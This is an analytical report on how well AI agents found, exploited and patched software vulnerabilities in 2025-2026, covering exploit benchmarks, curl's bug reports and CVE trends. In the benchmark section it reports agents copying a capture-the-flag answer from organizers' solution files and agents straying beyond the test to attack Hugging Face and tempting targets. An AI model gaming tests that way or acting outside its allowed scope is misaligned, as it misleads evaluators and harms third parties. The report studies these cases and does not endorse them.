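AI systems began fixing flaws later than they began finding them, and fewer figures are available on the fixes. Lbath and colleagues date the first unaided patching to October 2025, four months after the first unaided discovery. By then CodeMender, an agent from Google DeepMind, had contributed 72 security fixes to free software projects. This record is useful, but nobody can calculate how often CodeMender was right without knowing how many fixes it wrote or submitted.

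Another agent, PortGPT, adapts existing Linux fixes to older versions, and maintainers merged every one it submitted. This is easier than writing a new fix, because a correct one already exists. In OpenAI's Patch the Planet, where engineers help write the patches, maintainers merged 69% of them.

The lowest error rate comes from OpenAI's Defense Factory, a system that writes and checks fixes for OpenAI's partners. According to the survey, the partners rolled back 0.53% of its fixes. This rate is the survey's main reason for rating patching as expert work in September 2026.

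A rollback rate mostly measures damage that people notice. Someone will remove a fix that breaks the software, but if a fix leaves part of the flaw in place, the software may keep running and give nobody a reason to revisit it. Earlier research that Lbath and colleagues cite found that about 7% of 4,080 security fixes did not fully remove the flaw. The Defense Factory's fixes could be incomplete just as often and still have a rollback rate of 0.53%.

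Heelan's test shows how easily an expert can make this mistake. When he read o3's report of the new flaw, he realized that his proposed fix for the first flaw was insufficient. He went back through the model's earlier reports and found that some contained the same error and others described the problem. In principle he would have written a better fix with the model's help, but he doubted that he would have read so many reports, most of them wrong, carefully enough to notice the problem.

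Fixes are the least measured part of the record, largely because they are hard to check automatically. A crash can prove that a memory flaw exists, but nothing as simple proves that a patch has removed the cause without breaking anything else. The AI Cyber Challenge came closer than most tests by running each patch against the proofs of vulnerability from all seven teams, so a patch that stopped only its own team's proof could fail. Few real projects have that many independent teams attacking the same flaw.

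A second model can review a fix, but on a benchmark of real fixes, one such reviewer agreed with careful human review only 85% of the time. Maintainers' decisions are a better guide to whether a fix works, but they take time, and a maintainer may reject a correct fix for its style or accept a flawed one in a hurry. AI developers could help by publishing how many fixes their systems wrote, how many maintainers accepted, and how many later needed another repair.

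### How far to trust the survey

AI agents did most of the work on the survey's map. They searched a collection of more than 50,000 sources, read the most relevant ones and proposed a rating for each task and level of access, with a quotation to support every value. Two authors then rated 16 of the same items themselves and agreed with the agents about the autonomy level on only 10. The authors wrote fuller scoring rules and had the agents score everything again. In a second review, the authors agreed with the agents on 15 of 16.

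The first result is the better test of the automated scoring. The authors wrote the new rules after seeing where they and the agents had disagreed, and in the second review they were checking the agents' answers against the sources, which makes agreement more likely. This matters less for the final map because the two authors reviewed every entry and corrected those they thought wrong. The map is therefore best treated as the judgment of two informed people. They agreed on the autonomy level for 88% of the entries they both rated. For 25 entries with no published success rate, they chose the correctness class themselves from other evidence.

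The agents that scored the evidence were also Claude models, and some of the highest ratings went to Anthropic's systems. Repeating the scoring with another company's models would be an easy way to check for bias.

Excluding results that rest only on developers' own reports barely changes the main finding. Agents still discover and validate flaws unaided, but the date moves from June to August 2025 because XBOW's result is excluded. The claims about checking fixes are weaker. Without those reports, the date for unaided patch checking moves from October 2025 to September 2026, and systems that anyone can sign up for fall from A4 to A3.

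Some figures from developers pass even this stricter test. OpenAI's rollback rate passes with a grade of E2, which requires details that an outsider could check, but not that anyone has checked them. The Defense Factory's result supports the expert ratings for both writing and checking fixes, so an independent audit of a few hundred of its fixes would do more to settle this part of the record than another count of newly found flaws.

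## What benchmark scores show, and whether 2026 brought a jump

Much of the evidence that AI's hacking ability jumped in 2026 comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a grading method. Testers can use them to compare models within days of a release. Findings in real projects are harder to compare, because maintainers can take months to accept or reject them and some projects are harder to search than others. Benchmark scores depend heavily on what the test requires, how much help the agent gets and how many tries it has.

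### What each kind of test measures

Capture-the-flag puzzles come from contests in which human hackers must find and exploit a weakness in a target system to read a hidden string of text, the flag. The AI Security Institute (AISI) sorts its puzzles into four levels of difficulty. No model could complete the expert level before April 2025. A year later, GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% on that level and Mythos Preview 68.6%, a gap within the margin of error, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. AISI's first report on Mythos Preview had put its score at 73%, 4.4 points above the later figure, which is more than the 2.8 points between the two models. Each puzzle tests a single skill, often on a small program written to contain a flaw.

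CyberGym tests agents on 1,507 past flaws in real software. The agent gets a description of a flaw and must write an input that crashes the old version of the program but not the repaired one. Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* reports June 2026 scores of 85.6% for GPT-5.5-Cyber, 83.8% for Mythos 5 and 81.8% for the ordinary GPT-5.5. These scores measure how often an agent can reproduce a known flaw, but not whether it could have found the flaw itself or could exploit it.

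*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) splits the work that follows a crash into stages. It uses 41 flaws in V8, the engine that runs websites' code in Chrome, and has 16 rungs, from reaching the faulty code to running the attacker's own program. In between, the agent has to gain control of memory inside the engine and then break out of the area where the engine confines untrusted code. The agent gets the published fix, so these are n-days, and V8's normal protections are on. Mythos Preview reached the top rung on 18 of the 41 flaws. None of the eight publicly available models reached it in the main test, though GPT-5.5 did once in OpenAI's own harness.

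A score based only on crashes can hide a large difference in the ability to build exploits. Mythos Preview triggered 37 of the flaws and GPT-5.5 triggered 27, which makes them look fairly close, but Mythos Preview built 18 complete exploits and GPT-5.5 built none.

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) is larger and covers more kinds of software. It contains 898 past flaws, of which 520 are in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel. The agent gets a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, and has two hours to turn that input into an exploit that runs code of the agent's choosing. The standard protections are turned off. Mythos Preview exploited 157 flaws (17%) and GPT-5.5 exploited 120 (13%). Of the kernel flaws, GPT-5.5 exploited 22, Mythos Preview exploited 12, and no other model exploited more than one.

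Scores on both exploit tests rose quickly. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced a model that scored 100% on ExploitBench and 42.4% on ExploitGym. Radar Digital's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 48.5% on ExploitGym* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI restricts to authorized security researchers, reached 48.5% on ExploitGym in November.

AISI uses simulated networks to test whether an agent can keep a long attack going. One, called The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from scouting a company's network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete them. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while Opus 4.6, the next best at the time, averaged 16. GPT-5.5 later finished in 2 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, the successor to GPT-5.5, finished in 7 of 10. With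 only ten attempts per model, a gap at least that wide would appear about 7% of the time even if GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were equally good.

These networks have no active defenders, and agents face no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI expects undefended networks to become so easy that they no longer distinguish between the best models, and is building versions with monitoring and live responses to intrusions.

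| Test | What the agent gets | What counts as success | A recent high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's expert puzzles | A target system | Reading the hidden flag | 71.4% (GPT-5.5) |
| CyberGym | A description of a past flaw | A crash that the repaired version does not have | 85.6% (GPT-5.5-Cyber) |
| ExploitBench | A description and the published fix | Rungs reached, out of 16 | 100% (GPT-6 Astra) |
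| ExploitGym | A description and an input that triggers the flaw | Running its own code through that flaw | 48.5% (GPT-6 Cyber) |
| The Last Ones | Access to a simulated network | All 32 steps | 7 of 10 attempts (GPT-5.6 Sol) |

None of these tests measures how well an agent finds unknown flaws in a large body of source code, because nobody knows how many there are. Shi and colleagues point out that tests which count only flaws already on a list give an agent no credit for finding other real ones.

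### How the conditions change a score

In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024), an early and widely quoted study, Fang, Bindu and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4 on 15 known flaws. It exploited 13 of them (87%) when given their public descriptions, but only one (7%) without the descriptions. The 87% was an achievement for 2024, but it measured GPT-4's ability to exploit flaws that other people had already found and explained.

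Newer tests vary in how much they tell the agent. *SEC-bench Pro* (Lee, Liu et al., 2026) notes that the descriptions and crash reports in some benchmarks can name the faulty function, which removes much of the uncertainty that a real bug hunter faces. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji et al., 2025) lets testers vary how much the agent is told, from no information about the flaw to a full account of it. More benchmarks should do this, because the drop in score when that information is withheld is a better measure of an agent's ability to search than either score alone.

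**Protections.** Operating systems and browsers have defenses that make flaws harder to exploit, for instance by placing a program's memory at unpredictable addresses. Wang and colleagues switched these back on for ExploitGym and reran the tasks that agents had already solved. Mythos Preview's successes fell from 157 to 45, GPT-5.5's from 120 to 21, and GPT-5.4's from 54 to 3. Some of that drop is probably chance, since an agent that solves a task once may fail it the next time even under the same conditions. But most of it must be due to the protections. They also widened Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5, from about 1.3 times as many successes to about twice as many.

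Some benchmark tasks are faulty or impossible, so even a perfect agent would not score 100% on every benchmark. Epoch AI found that about 5% of CyberGym's descriptions are too vague to identify the intended flaw, and suspects that the leading models have in effect reached the highest possible score. ExploitGym's creators estimate that only 60% to 70% of its flaws allow an attacker to run code at all. GPT-6 Cyber's 48.5% would then be 69% to 81% of the highest possible score, leaving much less room for improvement than the raw score suggests.

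A model may have seen the answers to a test built on past flaws during training, because those flaws have public fixes and write-ups, and sometimes published exploits. OpenAI worried that this might have affected its own perfect score on ExploitBench, so it built a second test from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026 (*Path to Astra*, 2026). GPT-6 Astra scored 39.0% on the second test.

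GPT-6 Astra's drop from 100% to 39% can't all be attributed to memory, because the newer test also requires the exploit to work in official releases of Chrome, and OpenAI warns that some of the 20 flaws may not allow this. The older GPT-5.6 Sol fell even further, from 78.5% to 5.5%, or to 11.5% when fewer of its runs hit the limit on turns. GPT-6 Astra therefore kept its lead on flaws that neither model was likely to have seen in training, which is better evidence of progress than its perfect score on the earlier test.

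Puzzles have the same problem. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) cites a study called CTFusion, in which agents solved 14.4% of a much-reused set of puzzles but only 6.3% of those in live contests. When one agent in that study could search the web, its score rose from about 13% to 24%, and several of its answers came from published solutions.

**Unintended routes.** Milner and colleagues examined how six models obtained 1,056 correct flags. In 72.9% of cases, the record contained evidence of an attack that the agent had carried out. In another 10.9%, human reviewers confirmed that the agent had worked out the answer by sound reasoning. The remaining 16.2% had neither kind of support. In most of these, the flag was in a place where the agent could simply read it. In one case, the agent couldn't reach its target, so it copied the flag from the solution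 in the contest organizers' public files.

When only the attacks that agents carried out were counted, every model's score fell by 17% to 23% and the ranking of the models changed. On Cybench, a widely quoted set of 40 puzzles from professional contests, 31% of the flags were unsupported. AI models did much of the classifying, but security researchers who checked a sample of the verdicts agreed with about nine in ten.

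An unintended route can also be impressive. In ExploitGym, Mythos Preview captured 226 flags, 69 of them through a different flaw from the one it had been given, and GPT-5.5 captured 210, 90 of them that way. Sometimes the agent decided that the given flaw was useless and looked for another. ExploitGym doesn't count these captures as successes, which is reasonable for a test of a particular flaw, but counting them would narrow Mythos Preview's lead from 31% to 8%.

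Agents sometimes go outside the test. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were working on ExploitGym tasks at the time. OpenAI later built a simulation with tempting targets around the test. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went after them about half the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

### What repeated tries do

Developers often report the share of tasks a model solves at least once in several tries. If each try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

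1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>

OpenAI has used 16 tries for its own simulated networks, while AISI's averages are for single attempts. A model that succeeds 10% of the time would score 10% under AISI's method but could score about 81% under OpenAI's, because its chance of failing all 16 tries is 0.9<sup>16</sup>, or about 19%.

Real tries are seldom independent. On SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does without its source code, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of tasks in one try. The formula, which assumes independent tries, predicts 96% over four tries, but the actual figure was 68.7%. The formula fails because tasks differ in difficulty. For example, a model that always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest will score 50% whether it gets one try or a thousand. The formula therefore works well enough for a single task whose success rate is known, but not for converting a published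 average into a score for more tries.

The fairness of scoring an agent over many tries depends on how it will be used. Someone searching a private copy of a program for flaws can run an agent a thousand times and keep the one success, particularly if software can check the result. But an intruder in a monitored network may get only one try before somebody notices.

### Harnesses, time limits and safeguards

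Shi and colleagues ran the same models in different harnesses and got very different results. With feedback on its progress, GLM-5.2 reached 41.7% of the target points in one harness and 10.0% in another. Qwen3.7-Max scored 30.0% in one and zero in another. At the security company Endor Labs, Compagna (2026) tested Claude Fable 5 on 200 tasks that involved fixing flaws. Its security score was 19.0% in the first harness and 29% in a different one a week later.

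Changing the harness doesn't always help. Lee and Brumley sent agents reminders partway through a task. GPT-5.5 then gained control of memory inside the engine on 22 flaws instead of 13, but Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 to 8, partly because more of its runs ended in technical failures. If a new model in a new harness beats an old model in an old harness, the improvement may come from either the model or the harness.

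Time limits also favor some models over others. Opus 4.6 found nearly all of its ExploitGym exploits within half an hour, while Mythos Preview was still finding more well after two hours, so a short test would have understated the gap between them. Published scores for GPT-5.5 on ExploitGym range from the 13% that Wang and colleagues measured to the 25.95% that Neowin reports from OpenAI. A longer time limit may explain much of that difference, but comparing the 13% with a newer model's score would greatly overstate the improvement.

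Nearly all these scores come from models tested with their safeguards off. When Wang and colleagues turned OpenAI's default filters back on, the filters blocked all of GPT-5.5's exploit attempts, 88% of them before the agent had run any tools. The test used ordinary requests, so it doesn't show how well the filters would stop someone trying to get around them.

### Tests on current software

Testing agents on current software is one way to avoid old flaws and known answers. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges on current software and hardware with no planted flaws. The agent gets a goal that the testers can check and has to work out how to reach it. GPT-6 Astra completed 86 challenges (38%) and GPT-5.6 Sol completed 34 (15%). Neither completed any in the "elite" class.

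GPT-6 Astra did better on the "hard" challenges (39%) than on the "medium" ones (30%), so Irregular did not predict difficulty very accurately. Irregular also worked with OpenAI on the evaluation. Still, the evaluation is some of the best evidence that scores on old flaws reflect real ability, because agents cannot recall answers that don't exist yet.

One model scored 100% at hacking browsers, but models may do less well against websites. BB Arena, whose operator also sells practice targets for training AI models, gives agents 100 private web targets without source code or hints. Each target requires a chain of four steps, and partial progress doesn't count. BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* (2026) listed Claude Opus 5 first on November 25, with 22 targets solved.

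### Epoch AI's measurement of the jump

A single benchmark can mislead for any of these reasons, so in June 2026 Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index. Most of them test how well models exploit flaws, and only one tests defense. Epoch AI adjusted some scores to account for impossible tasks, placed each model on a common scale, and compared the results with the straight-line trend since early 2025.

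Mythos Preview's score in April 2026 was roughly what the trend predicted for November, which put it about 7 months ahead, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. The Mythos Preview figures are for the stronger version, which Glasswing participants received. When AISI tested that version, it became the first model to complete a simulated industrial network called Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

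The interval is wide, but even its lower end is a clear gain. The main weakness is that much of the lead comes from four tests: ExploitGym, ExploitBench, AISI's networks and Anthropic's own test on financial programs that run on the Ethereum blockchain. Anthropic says that no public exploit benchmark was hard enough for Mythos Preview when the model was announced, and that the company worked with the researchers who built ExploitGym and ExploitBench. Mythos Preview also had extra instructions on ExploitGym that other models didn't get. But new tests were necessary, because the best models all scored near the top of the older ones and even a large difference in ability would have been hard to see.

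Higher spending doesn't easily explain Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 in building exploits. On ExploitBench, a run of Mythos Preview cost about $204 on average, four times as much as a run of GPT-5.5 in the same harness. But Lee and Brumley ran GPT-5.5 nine times on each flaw across three set-ups, for about $385 per flaw, and it reached the top rung on one flaw. Three runs of Mythos Preview cost about $612 per flaw, and it reached the top rung on 18. Spending another $227 per flaw on GPT-5.5 seems very unlikely to have closed that gap.

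Mythos Preview was therefore a jump in building exploits, though its lead did not last long. By September, GPT-6 Astra had more than doubled GPT-5.6 Sol's result on Irregular's current software, which looks like another large step. The simplest explanation for two such steps so close together may be that the whole trend became steeper in 2026. If so, each new model would look like an exception when compared with the straight line Epoch AI fitted to earlier models.

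### Whether finding flaws improved as much

Epoch AI had no public benchmark for finding flaws that still separated the best models, so it counted high- and critical-severity CVE records from 21 notable organizations, including participants in Project Glasswing. The count was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. Epoch AI expected these counts to rise further, because records often appear some time after a discovery.

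Participants' accounts are consistent with a large improvement. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said the newest models had done the equivalent of a year's testing in under three weeks, though this claim also covered OpenAI's models. Mozilla considered Mythos Preview as good as elite researchers, but said the model had not found any entirely new classes of flaw.

But spending rose at the same time. Anthropic gave Glasswing participants credits, and OpenAI had its own program. If an organization spends 3.6 times as much on searching with the same model, it will find 3.6 times as many flaws, provided the number found per dollar stays the same. The credits could therefore explain all of the rise or only part of it. Mythos Preview found little new in curl, whose maintainers had already used several AI tools. This suggests that older models could have found many of the same flaws in other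 software if somebody had paid for the search.

Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview was very good at finding flaws, but that earlier models were too. It thinks the model's practical advantage was mostly that it raised fewer false alarms and judged severity better, partly because a model that can build an exploit can test whether a suspected flaw is real. Later evidence also suggests that finding and exploiting flaws are separate abilities. Anthropic reports that Opus 5, released in July, was better than its predecessor at finding flaws but well behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them.

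### AISLE's test of small models

The security company AISLE gave skeptics more direct evidence when it reported that some small open models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. Skeptics argue that if small models can do this, the ability was neither new nor expensive.

But AISLE gave the models the passages containing the flaws, and recognizing a flaw in a selected passage is much easier than finding it in a whole program. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, one of which contains a serious flaw. A small model recognizes the flaw 90% of the time when shown that function, but also raises an alarm on 5% of the sound ones. Run on the whole program, it would produce about 500 false alarms and have a 90% chance of flagging the real flaw. A test that includes only flawed passages wouldn't reveal this problem, since a model that always answered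 "yes" would get full marks. An obvious control is to also show the model the repaired version of each passage.

The model can also infer from the selection how much code matters. Many flaws depend on two or more pieces of code in different files, each of which looks harmless alone, and whoever chooses the passage has already brought them together. In Heelan's experiment, o3's success rate fell from 8% to 1% when he gave it nearly four times as much code, which gives some idea of how much the selection helps.

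AISLE's result is still useful evidence. A good harness can divide a program into passages, show each to a cheap model and send the ones it flags to a stronger model for checking. If that works, much of the ability to find flaws lies in the harness, and a defender with a modest budget could find many flaws without the best model. The test shows that one part of such a system is cheap, but not that the whole system would be.

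### What an equal-budget comparison would need

To measure how much of an improvement comes from the model rather than from higher spending, testers have to give an old and a new model the same budget to search the same code. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to run as Opus 4.6, so an equal budget would buy about five times as many runs of Opus 4.6. Suppose Mythos Preview has a 5% chance of finding a certain flaw in each run and Opus 4.6 has a 1% chance. Twenty runs of Mythos Preview would have a 64% chance of finding the flaw, and a hundred runs of Opus 4.6, for about the same money, would have a 63% chance.

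The code should be private or newer than both models' training data, and the testers should run each model in a common harness and in the one that suits it best. They should also repeat the whole search several times to see how much luck matters. They should test at several budgets, because a model that leads after $1,000 may have stopped improving by $20,000. On ExploitGym, Opus 4.6 stopped improving while Mythos Preview continued to improve.

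The budget also has to include the time people spend checking reports. In the example, if one run in ten produces a false alarm, the hundred runs of Opus 4.6 produce ten and the twenty runs of Mythos Preview produce two. If an engineer needs two hours to check each one, Opus 4.6 requires 16 more hours of work, which could easily cost more than the computing.

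## Whether the reported flaws are real and serious

The time people spend checking an AI system's reports depends mostly on how many are wrong. Even an accurate system can send more false reports than true ones, because most of the code it reads has no flaws.

### Why false alarms outnumber real flaws

Suppose a scanner checks 10,000 functions, 20 of which contain a vulnerability, and catches 18 of the 20. If it also flags 1% of the 9,980 sound functions, it produces about 100 false reports, so only 15% of its reports are real. If it flags only 0.01% of the sound functions, it produces about one false report, and 95% of its reports are real.

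Catching more flaws would hardly make the reports more reliable. If a scanner found all 20 but still had a 1% false-alarm rate, only 17% of its reports would be real flaws. Requiring a proof of vulnerability helps much more, because an agent that can't trigger a suspected flaw has a reason to drop it before a maintainer has to read the report.

Precision also falls as a program gets safer. Suppose the maintainers fix those 18 flaws, and then someone runs a different but equally good scanner. Only two flaws remain, among as many sound functions as before. With a 1% false-alarm rate, fewer than 2% of the new reports would be real, and even at 0.01%, only about 64% would be. A tool with an excellent record on neglected code can therefore look poor on a program that people have searched for years.

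### What curl received in 2025

Curl is a program of that kind, and Stenberg has written about its vulnerability reports for years. Curl began paying bounties for valid reports in 2019. According to Stenberg's *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), it had paid more than $90,000 for 81 genuine vulnerabilities by July 2025, but only about 5% of the reports it received in the first half of that year were genuine. The long-run share was about one in seven, based on the total of almost 600 reports given in Stenberg's *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025).

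Stenberg classed about 20% of the 2025 reports as "AI slop", meaning careless or invented reports that a model had obviously written. Most of the other invalid reports had no clear sign of AI, though he often suspected it.

Three or four members of curl's security team each spent between half an hour and three hours on every report, so a report took 1.5 to 12 hours of work in total. If one report in 20 is genuine, the team spends 30 to 240 hours checking reports for every real vulnerability. The true figure was probably near the low end, since few reports take each person three hours, but some team members had only about three hours a week for curl.

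In July 2025, Stenberg was considering whether to stop paying for reports. He thought this would discourage people who sent in AI output hoping for a reward, but not those who believed they were helping. Curl closed the bounty at the end of January 2026.

### What curl received in 2026

The invented reports had practically stopped by the spring. The end of the bounty, better models, or both may have helped, and the timing doesn't show which. The number of reports then went up, and better models are a likelier reason for that than the end of the bounty. In October, Stenberg wrote that curl had received hundreds of reports in the previous few months and that every one had involved AI to some extent. They were much too long, but they were usually accurate and often came with a working demonstration of the problem, which used to be one of the hardest things for a reporter to produce.

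The curl project accepted only one of the five vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview's scan reported in May. Stenberg explains that three of the others described limitations that curl's documentation already mentions, and the fourth was an ordinary bug. Curl still had many other vulnerabilities. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* reports that a later release fixed 18, a record for one curl release, with four of medium severity and 14 of low severity. People found them in a community effort after the Mythos scan. One had been in curl since March 2001.

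On August 24, Stenberg posted that Mythos reported no further flaws in curl and that OpenAI's scanner, Codex Security, listed none. AISLE then ran its own system on curl and sent 29 reports. Within days, the curl project accepted six as low-severity vulnerabilities, according to Fort (2026), in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*.

Fort, who works at AISLE, calls the result "six to zero". The score is not a very informative comparison, because the systems didn't have equal budgets and AISLE's engineers had been working on curl for about a year. Curl's developers had also used the other tools before, so some of the flaws those tools could find had probably already been fixed. But Stenberg had published the empty results before AISLE's findings came in, and curl's maintainers, not AISLE, decided which findings counted. This is therefore good evidence that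 a program can still have vulnerabilities when a leading AI system finds none.

The curl project published AISLE's full audit on October 14, the fifth official audit of curl by outsiders. In *A curl audit by Aisle* (2026), Stenberg credits the company's 35 published vulnerabilities to its tools and to the "team of skilled humans" behind them, so the total doesn't show what the tools would have found alone.

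Stenberg's *Daniel's week* email of October 9 said that curl had 24 vulnerabilities waiting for its next release, another record. One was the high-severity flaw that a researcher at Anthropic had found in September. Curl could keep using a piece of memory after freeing it, which is dangerous if an attacker can influence what the program stores there next. In *A UAF turned RCE* (2026), Stenberg calls the flaw "one of the worst vulnerabilities in curl in a long time" and the report "awesome". The curl team moved the release forward by a few weeks because of this flaw, and Stenberg described the others in the release as less serious. Ignoring AI-assisted reports would have saved the team a lot of work, but it would have missed the most serious flaw in the release.

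The curl team could not keep up with new reports. About ten arrived each day in mid-October, compared with about two a week in early 2025, according to Stenberg's *Daniel's week* email of October 24, 2026. Since October 26, curl has asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public and only high and critical ones in private. Stenberg (2026) explains in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that over 90% of submissions in recent years quickly turned out to be less than high severity. Making these public lets more people help judge them and check the fixes.

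Stenberg acknowledges that the rule gives attackers slightly longer to use a minor flaw before a fix is out. Someone could also mistake a serious flaw for a minor one and publish it, but he considers this unlikely because reporters almost never understate what they have found.

On November 5, Anthropic's OSS Scanner sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once, rating one medium and the other 44 low. Stenberg gives the maintainers' verdicts.

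| Curl's verdict | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability of low severity | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

The fix suggested in the completely wrong report would have introduced the vulnerability that the report warned about. But 41 of the 45 findings, or 91%, described something that needed fixing. Stenberg concluded that the reports were high quality but "way too eager" to call a problem a vulnerability. A second batch of 25, all of which the scanner rated low, arrived in early December. The team put off looking at it until after the next release, according to Stenberg's *Daniel's week* email of December 5, 2026.

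### When a bug is a vulnerability

The maintainers mostly agreed that the code the scanner flagged was wrong, but they disputed whether the mistakes could hurt anyone, which is the difference between a bug and a vulnerability.

Stenberg says that many AI-assisted reports depend on combinations of curl options that no real application is likely to use. In others, the unwanted behavior happens every time, so a developer who used curl that way would notice at once. He thinks both kinds are worth fixing as bugs, but that treating them as vulnerabilities protects nobody. A CVE record creates work for the curl project and for everyone who has to decide whether to act on it. The project can't ignore genuine but minor vulnerabilities, because the CVE program has an appeals process and somebody else would issue the record.

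One objection is that curl's maintainers can't see most of the software that uses it, so a strange combination of options may well exist in somebody's product. The maintainers are also overloaded, which gives them a reason to prefer the word "bug". Stenberg is open about this and says he wants to turn down more reports of flaws that don't hurt real users.

Curl's verdicts have therefore become stricter. Stenberg (2026) explains in *Scrutinize our assessments* that the label for "no vulnerability" also covers risks too small to count as low. Some of the 36 ordinary bugs in November might have counted as low-severity vulnerabilities a year earlier. The change makes the November share of 11% look worse. Earlier in 2026, about 43% of reports turned out to be ordinary bugs, so the scanner's 80% was unusually high, but the stricter standard explains part of the difference. Anyone can now read the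 public reports and argue for a different verdict.

The choice of standard can greatly change a precision figure. Independent firms confirmed 90.6% of the Mythos Preview findings they assessed, while curl confirmed 11% of the OSS Scanner's. If curl had counted every real defect as a success, its figure would have been 91%. The comparison is imperfect because the two figures cover different programs and perhaps different models, and Anthropic sent the firms the most severe-looking reports first.

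Stenberg says that human reporters, like AI systems, are bad at telling a bug from a vulnerability and at judging severity. Deciding whether a flaw matters requires knowing how people use the software, and the source code contains only part of that information.

### Why other projects may differ

Stenberg writes in *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) that after the Mythos scan, many people pointed out that curl is among the most heavily examined programs in the world, and he agrees that few other projects have had as much scrutiny in recent years. Many of curl's more serious and easier-to-find flaws are probably gone, so a new scanner should find fewer and milder flaws there than in most software, and a smaller share of its reports should be correct.

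Lbath and colleagues found that the share of confirmed reports varied widely between projects, from 5% at curl in 2025 to 97% at wolfSSL, an encryption library. The reports to curl came from anyone who hoped for a reward, while wolfSSL gave its figure in an October 2026 post about an Anthropic program for free software, so the gap does not measure how much AI systems improved.

Projects also have different rules about what deserves a CVE record. From January to August 2026, about 5,000 records mentioned the Linux kernel, according to *ИИ меняет поиск уязвимостей* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian report on research by Google. Antipov adds that some free software projects assign CVE numbers automatically, which can greatly increase the total. A problem that curl would call an ordinary bug might therefore get a CVE record in another project.

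Curl is still a useful test because its maintainers explain their verdicts and have nothing to gain from praising a particular AI company. But the low severity of the flaws found in it is weak evidence of what AI systems find in software that few people have examined.

### More records, with higher severity ratings

Lbath and colleagues analyzed the public list of CVE records to measure the trend across all software. They counted 89,749 records for the first ten months of 2026, 2.3 times the 39,638 for the same months of 2025. Almost all of this growth came after January, when the count was 4,302, only slightly above the 2025 monthly average. By October, the monthly count had reached 16,949.

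The increase covered every class of vulnerability, but it was uneven among the organizations that issue the records. GitHub, VulnCheck, Oracle, the Linux kernel, Chrome and Microsoft accounted for two thirds of it. Vendors and projects issued 2.8 times as many records for their own software as a year earlier, although that number had never grown more than 1.3-fold in a year between 2019 and 2025. Third parties, such as researchers and bug bounty programs, issued 1.6 times as many as they had a year earlier. Lbath and colleagues think this means that code owners have gained the most from AI systems so far.

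The new records also have higher severity ratings. The share with a critical or high rating was 46% in 2025 and 56% from July to October 2026. The share still rises when comparing only the same issuers and the same types of vulnerability, so a change in who files records does not fully explain the increase.

However, severity was already rising before 2026. With the set of issuers held fixed, the share was 38% in 2023, 42% in 2024 and 46% in 2025. At that rate it would have reached 50% in 2026, but it reached 57%, so about seven of the eleven points of increase are above the earlier trend. These ratings use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), and issuers may have become more generous with high scores. Comparing the same issuers over time can't rule that out.

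Lbath and colleagues also looked at how long vulnerabilities had existed before anyone reported them. Between July and October 2026, critical and high-severity flaws at least ten years old were reported at 6 to 11 times the monthly rate of 2025, counting only flaws in code they could date. This fits the discoveries of decades-old flaws in OpenBSD and OpenSSL.

Most of that increase, though, reflects the growth in total records. The October total was about 4.3 times the monthly average for 2025, and the rise in severity would bring the number of severe records to about 5.2 times its earlier level. Old flaws would therefore have surfaced about five times as often even if their share had stayed the same. Their share of the dated records rose by 6 to 9 percentage points, which is a real change but a much smaller one than "11 times" suggests. The flaw's age is known for most Linux kernel records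 but for only 2% to 3% of the others, so nobody knows whether the share of old flaws also rose in most software.

### How much of the rise comes from AI

Few vulnerability records identify the tool that found the flaw. Lbath and colleagues counted 2,290 records from the first ten months of 2026 that name an AI system as the finder, compared with 268 in 2025. They included records on lists published by AI companies. Records in this count made up between 2.4% and 2.8% of the total in each quarter of 2026.

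The total rose by about 50,000, and the discoveries credited to AI account for only about 4% of that increase. This is a minimum, because 57% of the 2026 records name no finder and a researcher who used a chatbot may be credited without any mention of it. These credits can miss a lot of AI use, as at curl, where every recent report involved AI.

Delays also keep the count low. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* describes security company VulnCheck's analysis of the first half of 2026. Anthropic had reported more than 23,000 findings through Project Glasswing, but only 126 had led to published CVE records. The CVE count doesn't measure how many findings were correct, because some were still waiting for confirmation or a fix and others may never need a record.

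The number of records was also growing before AI systems could find many vulnerabilities. *Google* (Greig, 2026), a news report for The Record, cites US government figures showing that annual submissions to the National Vulnerability Database rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, or about 29% a year. If the number of CVE records had grown at that rate in 2026, there would have been about 51,000 by the end of October, roughly 38,000 fewer than there actually were.

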